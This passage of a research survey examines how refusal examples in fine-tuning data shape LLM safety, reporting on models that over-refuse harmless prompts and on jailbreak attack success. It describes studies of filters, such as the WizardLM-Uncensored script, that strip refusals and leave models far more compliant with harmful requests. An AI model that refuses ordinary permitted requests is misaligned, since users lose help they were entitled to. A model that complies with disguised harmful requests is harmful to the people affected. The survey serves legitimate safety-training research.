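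| 200,000 WildJailbreak examples | 3.1% | 0.2% | 86.5% | 8.8% | 74.6% |

The model trained with WildJailbreak was much safer than the one trained on the original corpus, and it scored higher on AlpacaEval (74.6% vs. 72.7%) and MT-Bench (6.29 vs. 5.87). It scored 1.3 points lower on AlpacaEval than the model trained on the filtered corpus alone. Training on the older sources together made the model slightly more compliant with HarmBench requests than using no safety data, and training on Safe-RLHF alone made it much more compliant.

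The researchers attribute this to the preference pairs, in which the better answer may still be bad. Preference training needs only the comparison between the two answers, but SFT trains the model to reproduce the better one word for word. Bianchi and colleagues had decided against using HH-RLHF for SFT for a similar reason, because its responses to malicious questions were often generic and did not properly refuse. A dataset's name is therefore not a reliable sign of whether it contains refusals that a model can learn from.

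The mix of requests also mattered. A model trained on only the harmful half of WildJailbreak refused 54.4% of harmless prompts written to look like jailbreaks, compared with 1.6% for a model trained on all four kinds of request. A model doesn't automatically extend what it learns from refusing direct requests to disguised ones. When trained on only the direct requests, the model fulfilled 1.9% of HarmBench's direct requests but 57.5% of disguised ones.

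These runs strengthen the case for having refusals in the training data but somewhat weaken the case for keeping copied ones. The safest model in the experiment came from a corpus stripped of its original refusals, which gives some support to deletion, but a suitable dataset was added after the filtering. A developer who runs the same filter and adds nothing gets the 59.1% model, and one who adds the wrong dataset gets roughly the same result.

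### How many refusals a model needs

Bianchi and colleagues measured how a model's safety changes with the number of safety examples in its fine-tuning data. They took 2,000 questions that people had written to provoke a chatbot into bad behaviour, turned them into instructions, and had GPT-3.5-turbo write safe responses, most of them refusals. They then added 100, 300, 500, 1,000, 1,500 or all 2,000 of these examples to 20,000 general ones from Alpaca, a public corpus of machine-written instructions and answers. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on each mix. The amount of general data was the same in every mix.

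Without safety examples, the model gave unsafe responses to 44 of the 50 malicious instructions that the researchers checked by hand. Harmfulness, as scored by a model trained on human ratings, began to fall with 100 safety examples, or 0.5% of the mix. Most of the reduction came by 500 to 1,000 examples (2.4% to 4.8%). LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B behaved similarly. Ability hardly changed. With 2,000 safety examples, accuracy on yes-or-no reading questions was 77.1%, compared with 77.2% with none, and the AlpacaEval score was 33.0, compared with 30.2.

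With 2,000 safety examples, the model also produced false refusals, responding with exaggerated caution to more than half of 50 safe prompts from an early version of XSTest. It obeyed unsafe instructions more often when the safety examples were worded as the original questions ("How do I break into a house?") instead of as instructions ("Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house").

WildTeaming found a similarly steep curve in a much larger corpus. Adding 2,000 WildJailbreak examples, about half of them refusals, to the random half of filtered Tulu2Mix cut HarmBench attack success from 69.2% to 6.9% and toxicity from 67.8% to 0.1%. Adding 60,000 examples instead lowered attack success only a little further, to 2.5%. Disguised requests needed more data. The success rate of one set of human-written jailbreaks was 33.7% with 2,000 examples and 14.3% with 60,000.

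About a thousand good refusals in a corpus of some 150,000 examples therefore produced most of the safety gain on direct requests. So the share of a corpus that a filter deletes is a poor guide to its effect on safety. A phrase filter that removes 1% of such a corpus could remove every refusal the model would have learned from. But if the filter misses a few hundred refusals, it might do little damage, and careless filtering would then look safe in an experiment.

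The false refusals in Bianchi and colleagues' experiment probably had more to do with a lack of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones than with the number of refusals. Their 2,000 safety examples made up about 9% of the mix, and the only harmless look-alikes were any that happened to be in Alpaca. WildJailbreak made up 40% of the largest WildTeaming mix, yet false refusals on XSTest stayed at 8.8%, presumably because half of WildJailbreak's examples were harmless. The two studies used different versions of the test and different judges, but *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) supports the same explanation with newer models. It trained models on refusals together with either about 22,000 generic Alpaca examples or 248 harmless examples built around the phrases that had come to trigger refusals. Models trained with the generic data over-refused heavily, while those trained with the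 248 matched examples struck a much better balance between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

More safety data does not always lower attack success either. *GR-SAP* (2026) mixed safety examples into the data for fine-tuning OLMo 2 and Llama 3 on mathematics and other tasks. A 10% share kept harmful output low, but as the share approached 30%, Llama 3's harmful score on disguised requests rose from 0.86% to 8.07% in one setting. Both models had already been through safety training, so these results apply to preserving refusal behavior. A base model learning to refuse may need a different amount of safety data.

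### Learning to refuse without seeing the requests

A few hundred examples can teach a model to refuse harmful requests, even though such requests take many forms. One explanation is that the model may already have learned from pretraining which requests are dangerous, and needs SFT only to learn that an assistant declines them. An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, tested this idea by fine-tuning models on answers alone, a method they call Response Tuning.

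Response Tuning drops the prompt *x* from the SFT loss given earlier, which for one example leaves

$$L(\theta) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} -\log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

The researchers train the model on answers without their requests, each preceded only by a marker that opens the assistant's turn. At test time, they put a user's request before the marker as usual.

For the safety experiment, the researchers took 1,000 answers from each of three general corpora and added 100, 200 or 500 refusals from Bianchi and colleagues' dataset, again without the requests. They trained four base models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, and tested them on harmful prompts from four benchmarks. Models trained with the refusals declined far more of these prompts than models trained without them. With enough refusals in the training data, their refusal rates approached those of models trained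 on the same answers paired with the requests. The researchers found no substantial difference in false refusals between models trained with and without the requests.

So the models had learned to decline dangerous requests without any examples of dangerous requests. An and colleagues conclude that the link between dangerous requests and refusal must have come largely from pretraining. A smaller experiment without any training also suggests this. They showed base models a demonstration of four answers, one of them a refusal, without the requests. The models then handled both harmless and unsafe requests about as well as when the demonstration included the requests.

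The refusals themselves could still teach a model what to refuse, because An and colleagues deliberately used refusals that included an explanation. For example, "I cannot provide information that goes against the law, including breaking into someone's house" contains most of the original request. A model trained on this answer can learn that assistants decline to help with burglary, and then only needs to recognize that a prompt is about burglary. The experiment didn't include bare refusals such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", so it can't show whether they would have worked as well. Pairing answers with requests also helped somewhat, since the models trained without requests needed more refusals to reach similar rates.

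The finding means that much of the safety signal is in the text of the answers, which is the text that keyword filters search during data cleaning. In SFT, the loss covers only the answer's tokens, so harmful prompts don't teach caution once their refusals are removed. A prompt left without an answer contributes nothing, and a prompt paired with a compliant answer teaches the model to comply.

Response Tuning also suggests why deleting refusals can easily do so much damage. If fine-tuning data mainly shows a model that assistants can decline requests, a small number of examples is enough to teach this, and a filter that removes nearly all of them leaves the model with almost nothing to learn it from. If the model instead had to learn what is harmful from that data, it would need thousands of varied examples, and losing some of them would weaken its safety gradually.

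### Newer models

Most of these results come from LLaMA and Llama 2, released in 2023, but the direction of the effect has held up in later models. When Lambert and colleagues left out Tülu 3's safety datasets, the model's average safety score fell by 18 points. Kim and Kim trained a Llama 3.1 model on a mix of 1,280 examples, including 256 from Bianchi and colleagues. The model complied with only 2% of harmful prompts, but it also declined many harmless ones.

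Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran the closest recent test in *Safety Mid-Training*. They fine-tuned three sizes of the Qwen3 base model on about 10,000 examples, which were either all general or half general and half safety. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the reasoning in one version of the training examples, and each base model wrote its own in the other. The table shows attack success rates averaged over seven tests.

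| Qwen3 base model | Before SFT | Claude's reasoning, half safety data | Claude's reasoning, no safety data | Own reasoning, half safety data | Own reasoning, no safety data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 30.4% | 17.2% | 37.3% | 17.2% | 26.3% |
| 4B | 34.1% | 22.8% | 29.1% | 10.8% | 13.6% |
| 8B | 25.4% | 10.5% | 20.4% | 12.6% | 11.6% |

In five of the six comparisons, the model trained without safety examples was less safe. With Claude's reasoning, attack success roughly doubled for the smallest and largest models. Leaving out the safety data also did not improve general ability. With Claude's reasoning, average scores on seven ability tests were 0.3 to 0.9 points lower.

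But the effect is smaller than in Tulu2Mix, where attack success nearly tripled, and it disappears for the 8B model trained on its own reasoning. Fine-tuning on purely general data even made the 4B and 8B models safer than they were before any SFT. The format of the examples may be part of the reason. Zhao and colleagues had the models reason about the user's goal and the possible consequences of an answer for general requests as well as harmful ones, so the models may have learned some caution from the general data. The pretraining data of recent base models may also include many chatbot refusals, though this experiment doesn't test that.

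Zhao and colleagues mainly propose teaching safety before SFT, by training the base model on its own worked reasoning about both harmful and ordinary requests. After this training, leaving safety examples out of SFT raised the 8B model's attack success rate only from 3.4% to 5.1%. With two other kinds of safety data added before SFT, the same omission raised the rate more, from 5.0% to 15.9% for one and from 4.6% to 18.0% for the other. Refusals in the fine-tuning data may therefore matter less for a model that learned safety earlier, but a developer would have to test this on the specific model.

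Some models can become safer without refusal examples. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* includes versions of Olmo 3 trained directly from the base model by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs instead of training the model to imitate examples. On the benchmark where the base model gave 39.0% unsafe answers, the version rewarded for following precise instructions gave 10.3%, and the version rewarded for general chat gave 55.7%. Refusal examples are therefore not the only influence on safety, but the model that had been through SFT for ordinary chat did much better, at 3.0%.

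The trade-off with false refusals also persists in recent models. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) built refusals and matching harmless examples in 44 languages and fine-tuned several recent models on these and general data. For the chat version of Olmo 3 7B, attack success on a multilingual version of HarmBench fell from 21.5% to 4.3%, while false refusals rose from 2.7% to 28.4%. For Llama 3.1 8B, attack success fell from 15.9% to 1.7%, while false refusals rose from 4.5% to 14.1%. Subsequent preference training reduced false refusals to 5.3% for Llama, but only to 19.8% for Olmo.

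Unlike in WildJailbreak, matched harmless examples did not prevent false refusals here. Some of the rise in false refusals may come from the test, since human raters agreed with only 65% of its "harmless" labels. Grade-school maths scores also fell, by 7 points for Olmo and 16 for Llama, which Neuwinger and colleagues think may reflect the quality of the general data in their mix. They did not train a version on the general data alone, so their results can't separate the effects of the refusal examples from those of another round of fine-tuning.

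## The case for rewriting refusals instead of keeping or deleting them

A developer who finds a stock refusal in the corpus can also edit the answer and leave the example in place. People who favour this agree that refusal examples teach a model to turn down dangerous requests, and that copied boilerplate teaches it a bad habit. They argue that the rationale teaches the model what is wrong with a request, while the opening "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" teaches it to refuse anything that looks similar. They therefore think a cleaning script should cut that sentence and keep the rest.

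Rewriting refusals is part of a wider change in safety training. *ALTSTEER* (2026), a paper on steering models towards constructive answers, describes a growing body of work that trains models to give explanations and safer alternatives instead of bare refusals.

### Cutting the stock sentence

Kim and Kim ran the most direct test. They fine-tuned four base models (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B) on 1,024 general examples from Alpaca and 256 safety examples from Bianchi and colleagues' dataset. Only the wording of the 256 safety answers changed between runs. A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, first rewrote each answer as one refusal statement followed by a rationale of at least two sentences. It then produced variants by moving the statement, cutting it or cutting the rationale. Two more variants also had no refusal statement. The rationale named the requested act in one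 ("Counterfeiting money is illegal") and referred to it vaguely in the other ("this kind of behavior").

The table shows how often the Llama model complied with two sets of harmful requests (AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct) and two sets of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones (the safe half of XSTest and a similar set, OKTest).

| Safety answers used in training | AdvBench (lower is better) | MaliciousInstruct (lower is better) | Safe XSTest prompts (higher is better) | OKTest (higher is better) |
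|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement, then rationale | 2% | 2% | 39% | 41% |
| Statement in the middle of the rationale | 3% | 3% | 58% | 52% |
| Statement after the rationale | 2% | 4% | 60% | 54% |
| Statement only | 3% | 2% | 48% | 44% |
| Rationale only | 2% | 6% | 71% | 60% |
| Rationale only, vague about the request | 3% | 2% | 66% | 60% |
| Rationale only, naming the request | 4% | 5% | 80% | 72% |

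Cutting the refusal statement from each of 256 training answers, leaving only the rationale, raised one model's compliance with harmless XSTest prompts from 39% to 71%. Naming the requested act in the rationale raised it further, to 80%. The other three models complied with 37–49% of these prompts after training on both the statement and the rationale, 65–75% after training on the rationale alone, and 72–83% when the rationale named the request. In models of about 70 billion parameters, cutting the statement raised compliance from 50% to 75% for Llama and from 42% to 79% for Qwen.

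Answer length doesn't explain the difference. When Kim and Kim kept only the first sentence of each rationale, the answers were about as long as the bare statements (98 characters on average, compared with 89), yet the Llama model complied with 74% of the harmless XSTest prompts. Increasing the number of safety examples from 256 to 2,048 lowered compliance from 48% to 16% for the statement-only model, but only from 71% to 70% for the rationale-only model.

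Safety probably declined slightly. On MaliciousInstruct, Llama's rate of harmful answers rose from 2% to 6%, which is four more answers out of 100, or about one and a half standard errors. With GPT-5.1 as the judge, the rate rose only from 0% to 2%. Naming the request reduced safety more consistently. In all four models and on both harmful sets, the versions trained to name the request complied slightly more often than those trained on both parts, by one to eight percentage points. With GPT-5.1 as the judge, compliance was higher in seven of the eight comparisons and tied in the other.

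On four harder benchmarks that include jailbreaks, the Llama model complied with an average of 21% of harmful prompts after training on both the rationale and the stock refusal statement, 20% after training on the rationale alone and 25% after training on the statement alone. Mistral complied with 16%, 15% and 27%, respectively. Training on the statement alone protected these two models least against disguised requests, but the choice made little difference for Gemma and Qwen. Kim and Kim did not run these benchmarks on the models trained on rationales that named the request, which were the best at avoiding false refusals.

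Training on the rationale alone, instead of on both parts, changed general ability little. The average score on six tests rose for Mistral and fell for the other three models, in each case by about a point or less. Scores on individual tests changed more, and Qwen's score on grade-school maths fell from 76% to 69%.

The false-refusal figures come from a strict automatic judge, which counted any answer containing a disclaimer or ethical caution as a refusal, even if the requested help followed. Under a more lenient standard, the rationale-only Llama model complied with 81% of harmless XSTest prompts instead of 71%. Training on the stock sentence presumably makes apologetic openings more common, so part of the 32-point gap may come from answers that apologise and then help. Kim and Kim don't give the lenient scores for the other variants that would show how large that part is. Human raters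 applying the strict criteria found that the rationale-only model complied with 74% of the prompts, close to the automatic judge's 71%.

### How a fixed opening becomes tied to surface words

The problem seems to be putting the statement at the beginning of the answer. Moving it to the end barely changed the answer's wording, but compliance with harmless XSTest prompts rose from 39% to 60%.

The SFT loss offers a possible reason. Suppose that a safety answer consists of a statement *s* followed by a rationale *r*. Its loss splits into two terms:

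$$-\log p_\theta(s, r \mid x) = -\log p_\theta(s \mid x) - \log p_\theta(r \mid x, s)$$

The first term trains the model to produce the stock sentence directly from the request. The second trains it to explain a refusal it has already made, which comes too late to affect the choice. Because *s* is nearly the same in every safety example, the model can reduce the first term with any feature that separates the 256 harmful requests from the 1,024 general ones, and words such as "kill" and "steal" are often enough. Without *s*, the loss is −log *p*(*r* | *x*), and the model has to begin with an explanation that fits the request. An answer about killing a Python process (stopping a running program) is unlikely to begin with "Killing is illegal".

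Kim and Kim propose a similar cause, that fixed templates become associated with surface words in the prompt. In the simplest of several tests, they put "Thank you for asking!" in front of every rationale. The phrase isn't a refusal, but the Llama model's compliance with harmless XSTest prompts fell from 71% to 44%, nearly as low as with the apology. When asked how to fix a cracked pipe, the model thanked the user and recommended a plumber. So the damage comes largely from a fixed opening used only in safety examples, regardless of its wording.

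Varying the wording of the boilerplate refusal statement helped less than removing the statement. When trained on 15 different refusal statements instead of a fixed one, the Llama model complied with 55% of the harmless XSTest prompts. The same change raised Mistral's compliance with harmful AdvBench requests from 1% to 10%.

The best causal evidence comes from an experiment with five keywords: drug, kill, money, steal and shoot. For each word, Kim and Kim made a version of the training data in which they added the stock sentence only to answers whose requests contained that word, about 51 of the 256. Adding it to the "shoot" examples cut the Llama model's compliance with harmless "shoot" prompts from 88% to 72%, while adding it to the examples for any of the other four words left compliance at 88–90%. The result for "money" was less clear, because compliance fell from 60% to 36% when "money"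 was the chosen word but also fell to 42% in each of the other four versions.

The researchers also measured the entropy of each model's first token, which is near zero when the model is almost certain of the token and higher when it spreads its probability over many. On harmless XSTest prompts, the Llama model's average entropy was 0.25 after training on both parts and 0.84 after training on the rationale alone. They then blanked out the words of each prompt one at a time to see which most influenced that token. The model trained on both parts depended mainly on a risky-looking word for 48 of 79 harmless XSTest prompts, while the rationale-only model depended on words that conveyed the meaning of the request for 78 of the 79. The researchers sorted these words by hand, so the counts depend on their judgement, but the results agree with the keyword experiment.

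Recent finished models have the same weakness. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) took harmless prompts that eight instruction-tuned models refused and replaced one word in each with a synonym. Refusals fell by 3 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model, while replacing a word the researchers expected to have no effect changed the rate by at most 2 points. These models had much more training than SFT on a few hundred refusals, so the finding doesn't show that a stock sentence caused their weakness.

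Rewriting the answers can't remove all false refusals, because the requests are part of the cause. Lu and colleagues measured how much a training step on one prompt changes a model's predictions on another. Harmful prompts strongly influenced predictions on harmless look-alikes throughout safety training, which helps explain why refusals of both rose together in their experiments. Even Kim and Kim's best Llama model failed on a fifth of the harmless XSTest prompts.

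*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* tests another remedy, which keeps the refusals and adds matched harmless examples. The researchers used GPT-4o to strip the harmful intent from training requests. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening the cabinet legally. A model based on Llama 3 refused 3.6% of these harmless versions before safety training and all of them after training on the refusals alone. When generic Alpaca examples were mixed in, the model refused 96% of grade-school maths problems. With the matched examples instead, it refused 1%, but attacks on one benchmark succeeded 8.0% of the time, up from 1.4%. A developer could combine matched examples with rewritten refusals, but neither study tried this.

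### Editing an answer and deleting an example

The experiments separate two meanings of "removing refusals". A keyword filter deletes the whole example, whereas an editing script deletes only the stock refusal sentence, so the model still trains on a version of the rest of the response. Neither method leaves any stock refusals, so a search for apologies would not distinguish the two corpora, but only the edited one still shows an assistant declining dangerous requests.

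Much of the disagreement over whether to delete or keep refusals may come from treating the removal of stock sentences and the removal of whole examples as the same operation, when a developer can do one without the other. Disclaimers spill over into ordinary answers, which is a reason to remove the stock sentences. But attack success nearly tripled after the WildTeaming researchers deleted refusals from Tulu2Mix, so there is also reason to keep the examples that contained them.

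Kim and Kim included safety examples in every run, so their experiment compares rewriting refusals with keeping them, but not with deleting them. They also tested Mistral's own chat version of the 7B model, which complied with 69% of AdvBench requests, compared with 4% for the base model trained on 256 rationales. This result only hints at the effect of deleting refusals, because Mistral has not disclosed its training data and the cause of the difference is unclear. The most informative missing experiment would compare four versions of a general corpus full of copied refusals, such as Tulu2Mix: untouched, with the refusals deleted, with only the stock sentences cut, and with as many examples deleted at random as there were refusals.

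Rewriting refusals is also harder than deleting them. In Bianchi and colleagues' dataset, 1,922 of 2,163 answers already opened with a refusal and then explained it, so Llama 3.3 70B could usually keep the existing explanation. Where there was none, it was instructed to write one. The instructions also had to cover sentences that combine the refusal and the explanation, such as an apology that includes its reason. A list of phrases can't handle these cases reliably, so the developer needs a capable model to read and rewrite every refusal. If most refusals in a dataset give no reason, that model would be writing much of the safety data itself.

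Some answers would become worse if a script cut the stock sentence. If an answer declines a harmful request and then fulfils it, as some in Tulu2Mix do, cutting the refusal leaves only the harmful part. In an admission of ignorance, such as "I don't have information about events after my training data ends", the stock sentence is the useful content, and there may be no rationale to keep in its place. Kim and Kim avoided both problems by using a purpose-made safety dataset and leaving out prompts unrelated to safety. A developer cleaning a mixed corpus would first have to sort the refusals by kind.

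A rationale-only model also never explicitly refuses. When asked how to blow up a house, it replied that this was illegal and dangerous, urged the user to follow the law, and suggested professional help with any problems at home. Some users may find this less clear than "I can't help with that". Phrase matching would also miscount such answers, so anyone testing a model trained on an edited corpus needs to evaluate the answers by their content.

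Rewriting refusals does not answer the objection that copying them spreads another company's policy. With GPT-3.5's apologies cut, the data still reflects which requests GPT-3.5 was trained to refuse.

### Reasoning before the refusal

If the problem is that the model starts refusing before it has assessed the request, another solution is to keep the stock refusal and put some reasoning before it. Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *THINK BEFORE REFUSAL* on 15 base models with 2 to 70 billion parameters. Their training set had 1,800 general examples from Alpaca and 200 harmful requests with refusals. The baseline version answered each harmful request with a standard refusal. The other two versions added a short reflection on the request before the refusal, written either by the base model itself or by GPT-4. In the notation used above, adding a reflection *c* changes the loss to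 −log *p*(*c* | *x*) − log *p*(*s* | *x*, *c*), so the model learns to refuse after it has described or assessed the request.

| Average compliance over 15 models | Refusal only | Reflection by the base model, then refusal | Reflection by GPT-4, then refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe XSTest prompts (higher is better) | 74% | 85% | 91% |
| Harmful XSTest prompts (lower is better) | 3.2% | 4.7% | 4.2% |
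| MaliciousInstruct (lower is better) | 3.8% | 5.9% | 3.7% |

Every model complied with more harmless XSTest prompts after training on either kind of reflection. Llama 2 70B gained the most, rising from 64% to 92% with its own reflections and to 96% with GPT-4's, while its compliance with harmful XSTest prompts stayed at zero. Gemma 2 2B, which had little room to improve, gained the least, rising from 89% to 91% with GPT-4's reflections. Scores on exam questions, maths and science stayed about the same. However, harmful answers again rose slightly, mainly when the base models wrote their own reflections.

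The five demonstrations that Si and colleagues gave the base models all used harmless requests, and each reflection just restated what the user wanted, as in "This query asks for the names of five countries". Learning to restate the request before refusing was enough to reduce false refusals substantially. This fits Kim and Kim's finding that a rationale works better when it names the requested act.

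Si and colleagues also varied the share of the 200 safety examples that contained a reflection, from none to all in steps of 10%. Llama 2 7B falsely refused less often as the share rose. When asked how to kill a Python process, the model trained without reflections refused. The model trained with reflections in half of the examples advised against killing the process and suggested restarting the computer. With reflections in all of them, the model noted that this was a programming question and then answered it. A partly cleaned corpus may therefore produce hedged, unhelpful answers rather than a mixture of good and bad ones.

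Every version kept the refusal statement, so a stock sentence does not always cause many false refusals, and the text before it also matters. The two studies' figures are not directly comparable, because Kim and Kim used different safety data and a stricter judge. After training on ordinary refusals, Llama 3.1 8B complied with 78% of the harmless XSTest prompts in Si and colleagues' study but 39% in Kim and Kim's. Si and colleagues didn't try the method with preference training. They also didn't train a model without the 200 harmful requests, so their study doesn't compare rewriting with deletion either.

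### Safe completions

OpenAI has taken rewriting furthest, by changing what a good answer to a risky request should contain. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how the company trained GPT-5 to give the most helpful answer that its safety rules allow. According to OpenAI's shorter companion piece of the same title, both the reasoning and chat versions received this training.

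The method addresses requests with both innocent and dangerous uses. Yuan and colleagues asked an earlier model, o3, for technical details on igniting a firework charge from a distance. It answered in full when the request was worded as an engineering problem, but replied "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" when the wording was a little more suspicious. GPT-5 declined to give the figures even for the engineering version, but it referred the user to professional standards and manufacturers' data and offered to draft questions for suppliers.

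For supervised fine-tuning, OpenAI's researchers show a reasoning model each request together with the relevant safety policy. The model responds with a full answer, a high-level answer without operational detail, or a refusal that gives a brief reason and constructive alternatives. A second model filters out unsafe answers. The researchers then train on the remaining reasoning and answers, paired with the original requests but without the policy text. Reinforcement learning follows, with a reward equal to the answer's helpfulness multiplied by its safety, each scored from 0 to 1. An answer that severely violates the policy scores 0 for safety, so its reward is 0 however helpful it is. A flat refusal might score 1 for safety but 0.1 for helpfulness, for a reward of 0.1. An equally safe refusal with good alternatives might score 0.6 for helpfulness, for a reward of 0.6.

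Yuan and colleagues compared safe-completion training with refusal training in two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, holding the architecture, the amount of safety training and the other data constant. They tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion version was safer on ambiguous requests and about equally safe on harmless and malicious ones. Its safe answers to malicious requests scored more than a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. Some of that gain comes from the scale, which gives a flat refusal the lowest score and an answer with suitable alternatives a 3.

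Human ratings avoid this problem because the reviewers compared pairs of answers without that scale. On 2,000 prompts, mostly about illegal activity, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion answer more helpful in 53% of pairs and the refusal-trained model's answer more helpful in 30%. However, the safe-completion model gave unsafe answers slightly more often on malicious requests for help with wrongdoing. Yuan and colleagues argue that these failures were probably less severe, since this model's unsafe answers were generally less harmful than those from the refusal-trained model.

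This is the best evidence that replacing flat refusals can work in a large commercial model, but it is weak evidence about the effect of cleaning a corpus alone, because OpenAI changed the SFT answers and the reinforcement-learning reward together. Yuan and colleagues describe the reward as the main change, so a developer who only rewrites refusals in an SFT corpus would be using the lesser part of the method.

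Training on richer refusals can also teach a model unwanted habits. *PsychoSafe* (2026) reports fine-tuning models on 8,019 refusals designed to be empathetic and to refer users to outside help. The models almost always refused and made referrals, but their answers were less relevant to what users had asked. A rewriting model that gives every refusal the same sympathetic opening and referral may simply replace one stock phrase with another. That may not help much, because "Thank you for asking!" did nearly as much damage as an apology.

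## What keyword, length, duplicate and quality filters remove

None of the four routine filters tests whether an answer declines a harmful request. They remove answers that contain a listed phrase, are too short, repeat another text or score badly, and refusals can do any of these, as can many other kinds of answer. The same script can therefore remove both boilerplate and examples that teach safety. This explains part of the disagreement between people who delete refusals, who expect to lose boilerplate, and people who keep them, who expect to lose lessons in safety.

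### Keyword filters

The best-documented case is the filter behind WizardLM-13B-Uncensored. It cut the original WizardLM corpus of instructions and GPT-3.5 Turbo answers from 70,000 rows to 54,974. In May 2023 the programmer Simon Willison matched the two files by instruction and identified the 15,026 missing rows, 21.5% of the original (*Comparing two training datasets using sqlite-utils*).

The model card describes the missing answers as "alignment / moralizing", but when Willison looked at random rows, he soon found some that seemed to have been removed by accident. One instruction asked for the most frequent digit in a text but supplied no text. The answer apologised, explained that an AI language model could not answer without the text, and asked the user to provide it, which is what a good assistant should do and involves no moralizing.

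Willison then found the script, which is mostly a long list of strings. The list includes "I cannot assist" and "prioritize ethical", but also "morally", "respectful", "I'm sorry," and "I'm an". Advice on writing a respectful email to a manager would match the word "respectful". If the script searches for each string anywhere in an answer, as such scripts usually do, "I'm an" would match a cover letter that begins "I'm an engineer" and a story where someone says "I'm anxious".

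Willison did not sort the 15,026 rows by kind, so his audit doesn't show how many were refusals of harmful requests. But the total suggests that the choice of strings matters a lot. The filter in *Instruction Tuning with Human Curriculum* removed 1–2% of its corpus, and WildTeaming's filter removed about 8% of Tulu2Mix. Part of the difference may come from the corpora, since machine-written instructions can easily refer to a text that isn't there.

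In the taxonomy of von Recum and colleagues, the answer about the missing text belongs under "cannot", as a case of missing context. They considered a category for ethical objections but dropped it because many refusals appealed to ethics, mostly alongside another reason. Strings such as "morally" therefore don't identify one kind of refusal.

They found refusals without a phrase list by searching for answers whose embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) were similar to those of a few known refusals. They had a language model check each candidate, then trained classifiers to sort refusals by reason. A developer could use a tool like this to delete disclaimers about missing abilities and keep refusals of dangerous requests.

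A phrase list can also remove a large share of refusals. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, gave 1,000 harmful instructions to two chat models and counted how often each opening appeared in the responses. Half of the responses from Llama 3 8B began "I cannot provide information". For Qwen2.5 7B, the most common five-word opening accounted for over 20% of responses, compared with about 1% on ordinary instructions. If a developer collected answers from that Llama model, a filter for that one phrase could delete half of the refusals.

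### Losing admissions of ignorance as well

A filter that matches "I'm sorry," removes both safety refusals and admissions of ignorance. How much this matters depends partly on whether a model treats the two kinds of response alike. Son and colleagues found that they overlap inside the model.

Son and colleagues compared refusals due to ignorance with refusals for safety, splitting each kind into a part that lay along a common direction in the model's activations and a part that didn't. At the layer where the two kinds matched best, the common part made up about 85–90% of each, measured by squared length. By their calculation, the common direction would make "sorry" and "regret" more likely and "yes" and "sure" less likely. The difference between the two kinds separated words such as "presently", associated with ignorance, from words such as "illegal" and "privacy", associated with safety,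 and became pronounced only in the last layers. Son and colleagues conclude that a model selects refusal first and the reason for it later.

Researchers tested whether these directions affect behaviour by adding them to the activations while models handled ordinary prompts. This generally made refusals more common, with a strong effect in a Llama model and weaker effects in Qwen and Gemma models. In one example, adding the part specific to ignorance made the model mention missing information in its refusal, and adding the part specific to safety made it mention harm.

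Safety refusals and admissions of ignorance share the word "sorry", so a phrase filter can't tell them apart. If a filter somehow deleted only the admissions of ignorance, the safety refusals would still show the model how to decline, and some of that might carry over to unanswerable questions. Admissions of ignorance would probably be a poorer substitute for safety refusals, since Son and colleagues' classifiers transferred well only from safety to knowledge. A filter that deletes both kinds leaves nothing to carry over. Son and colleagues did not test these predictions by training on a filtered corpus.

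They trained models on both kinds, in both orders. Models that learned to admit ignorance before learning to refuse harmful requests kept their general ability and factual accuracy. Models trained in the opposite order refused harmful requests at a high rate but lost a substantial amount of general ability and factual accuracy. Adding admissions of ignorance can therefore do harm, although the Gemma 4 developers found that theirs improved factual accuracy without drawbacks. The WizardLM row shows another risk, which is that a model that has never seen an assistant ask for a missing text may invent a digit instead.

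### Deduplication

Whether deduplication removes refusals depends on which text the script compares. A common method breaks each text into overlapping sequences of five words and measures what share of the sequences two texts have in common. For sets of sequences *A* and *B*, this is the Jaccard similarity:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Suppose two users send different 12-word requests and get the same 20-word refusal. Each chat has 32 words and so 28 five-word sequences. If the requests share no words, the chats share only the 16 sequences that lie entirely within the refusal. Together they contain 28 + 28 − 16 = 40 different sequences, so their similarity is 16/40. The table compares this with the similarity when the same two requests get an identical 150-word refusal.

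| | Same 20-word refusal | Same 150-word refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Five-word sequences in each chat | 28 | 158 |
| Sequences in both chats | 16 | 146 |
| Different sequences in total | 40 | 170 |
| Similarity of the whole chats | 0.40 | 0.86 |
| Similarity of the answers alone | 1.0 | 1.0 |

With a threshold of 0.8, a script that compares whole chats keeps both copies of the short refusal but drops one copy of the long one. More generally, for requests of *p* words and a shared answer of *a* words, the similarity is

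$$J = \frac{a-4}{2p + a - 4}$$

which reaches 0.8 only when *a* is at least 8*p* + 4. After 12-word requests, the shared answer must have at least 100 words. Stock refusals are rarely that long, so deduplicating whole chats mostly leaves them alone. The answers at risk are long ones with fixed text, such as a full page of helpline numbers that a model gives to everybody who mentions self-harm.

If a duplicate filter compares only the answers, hundreds of dangerous requests with the same one-line refusal count as duplicates, and only one survives. For SFT they aren't duplicates, because each teaches the model to give that refusal to a different request. Kim and Kim found that a fixed opening used only in safety examples causes many false refusals, which could be a reason to remove some of these examples, but it doesn't justify keeping only one.

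The GoatChat and Guanaco data is consistent with the calculation for whole chats. Bekbayev and colleagues removed 17.4% of the data by deduplicating the chats. Aligned answers still made up about a third of the remaining data, and they deleted these next.

### Length limits

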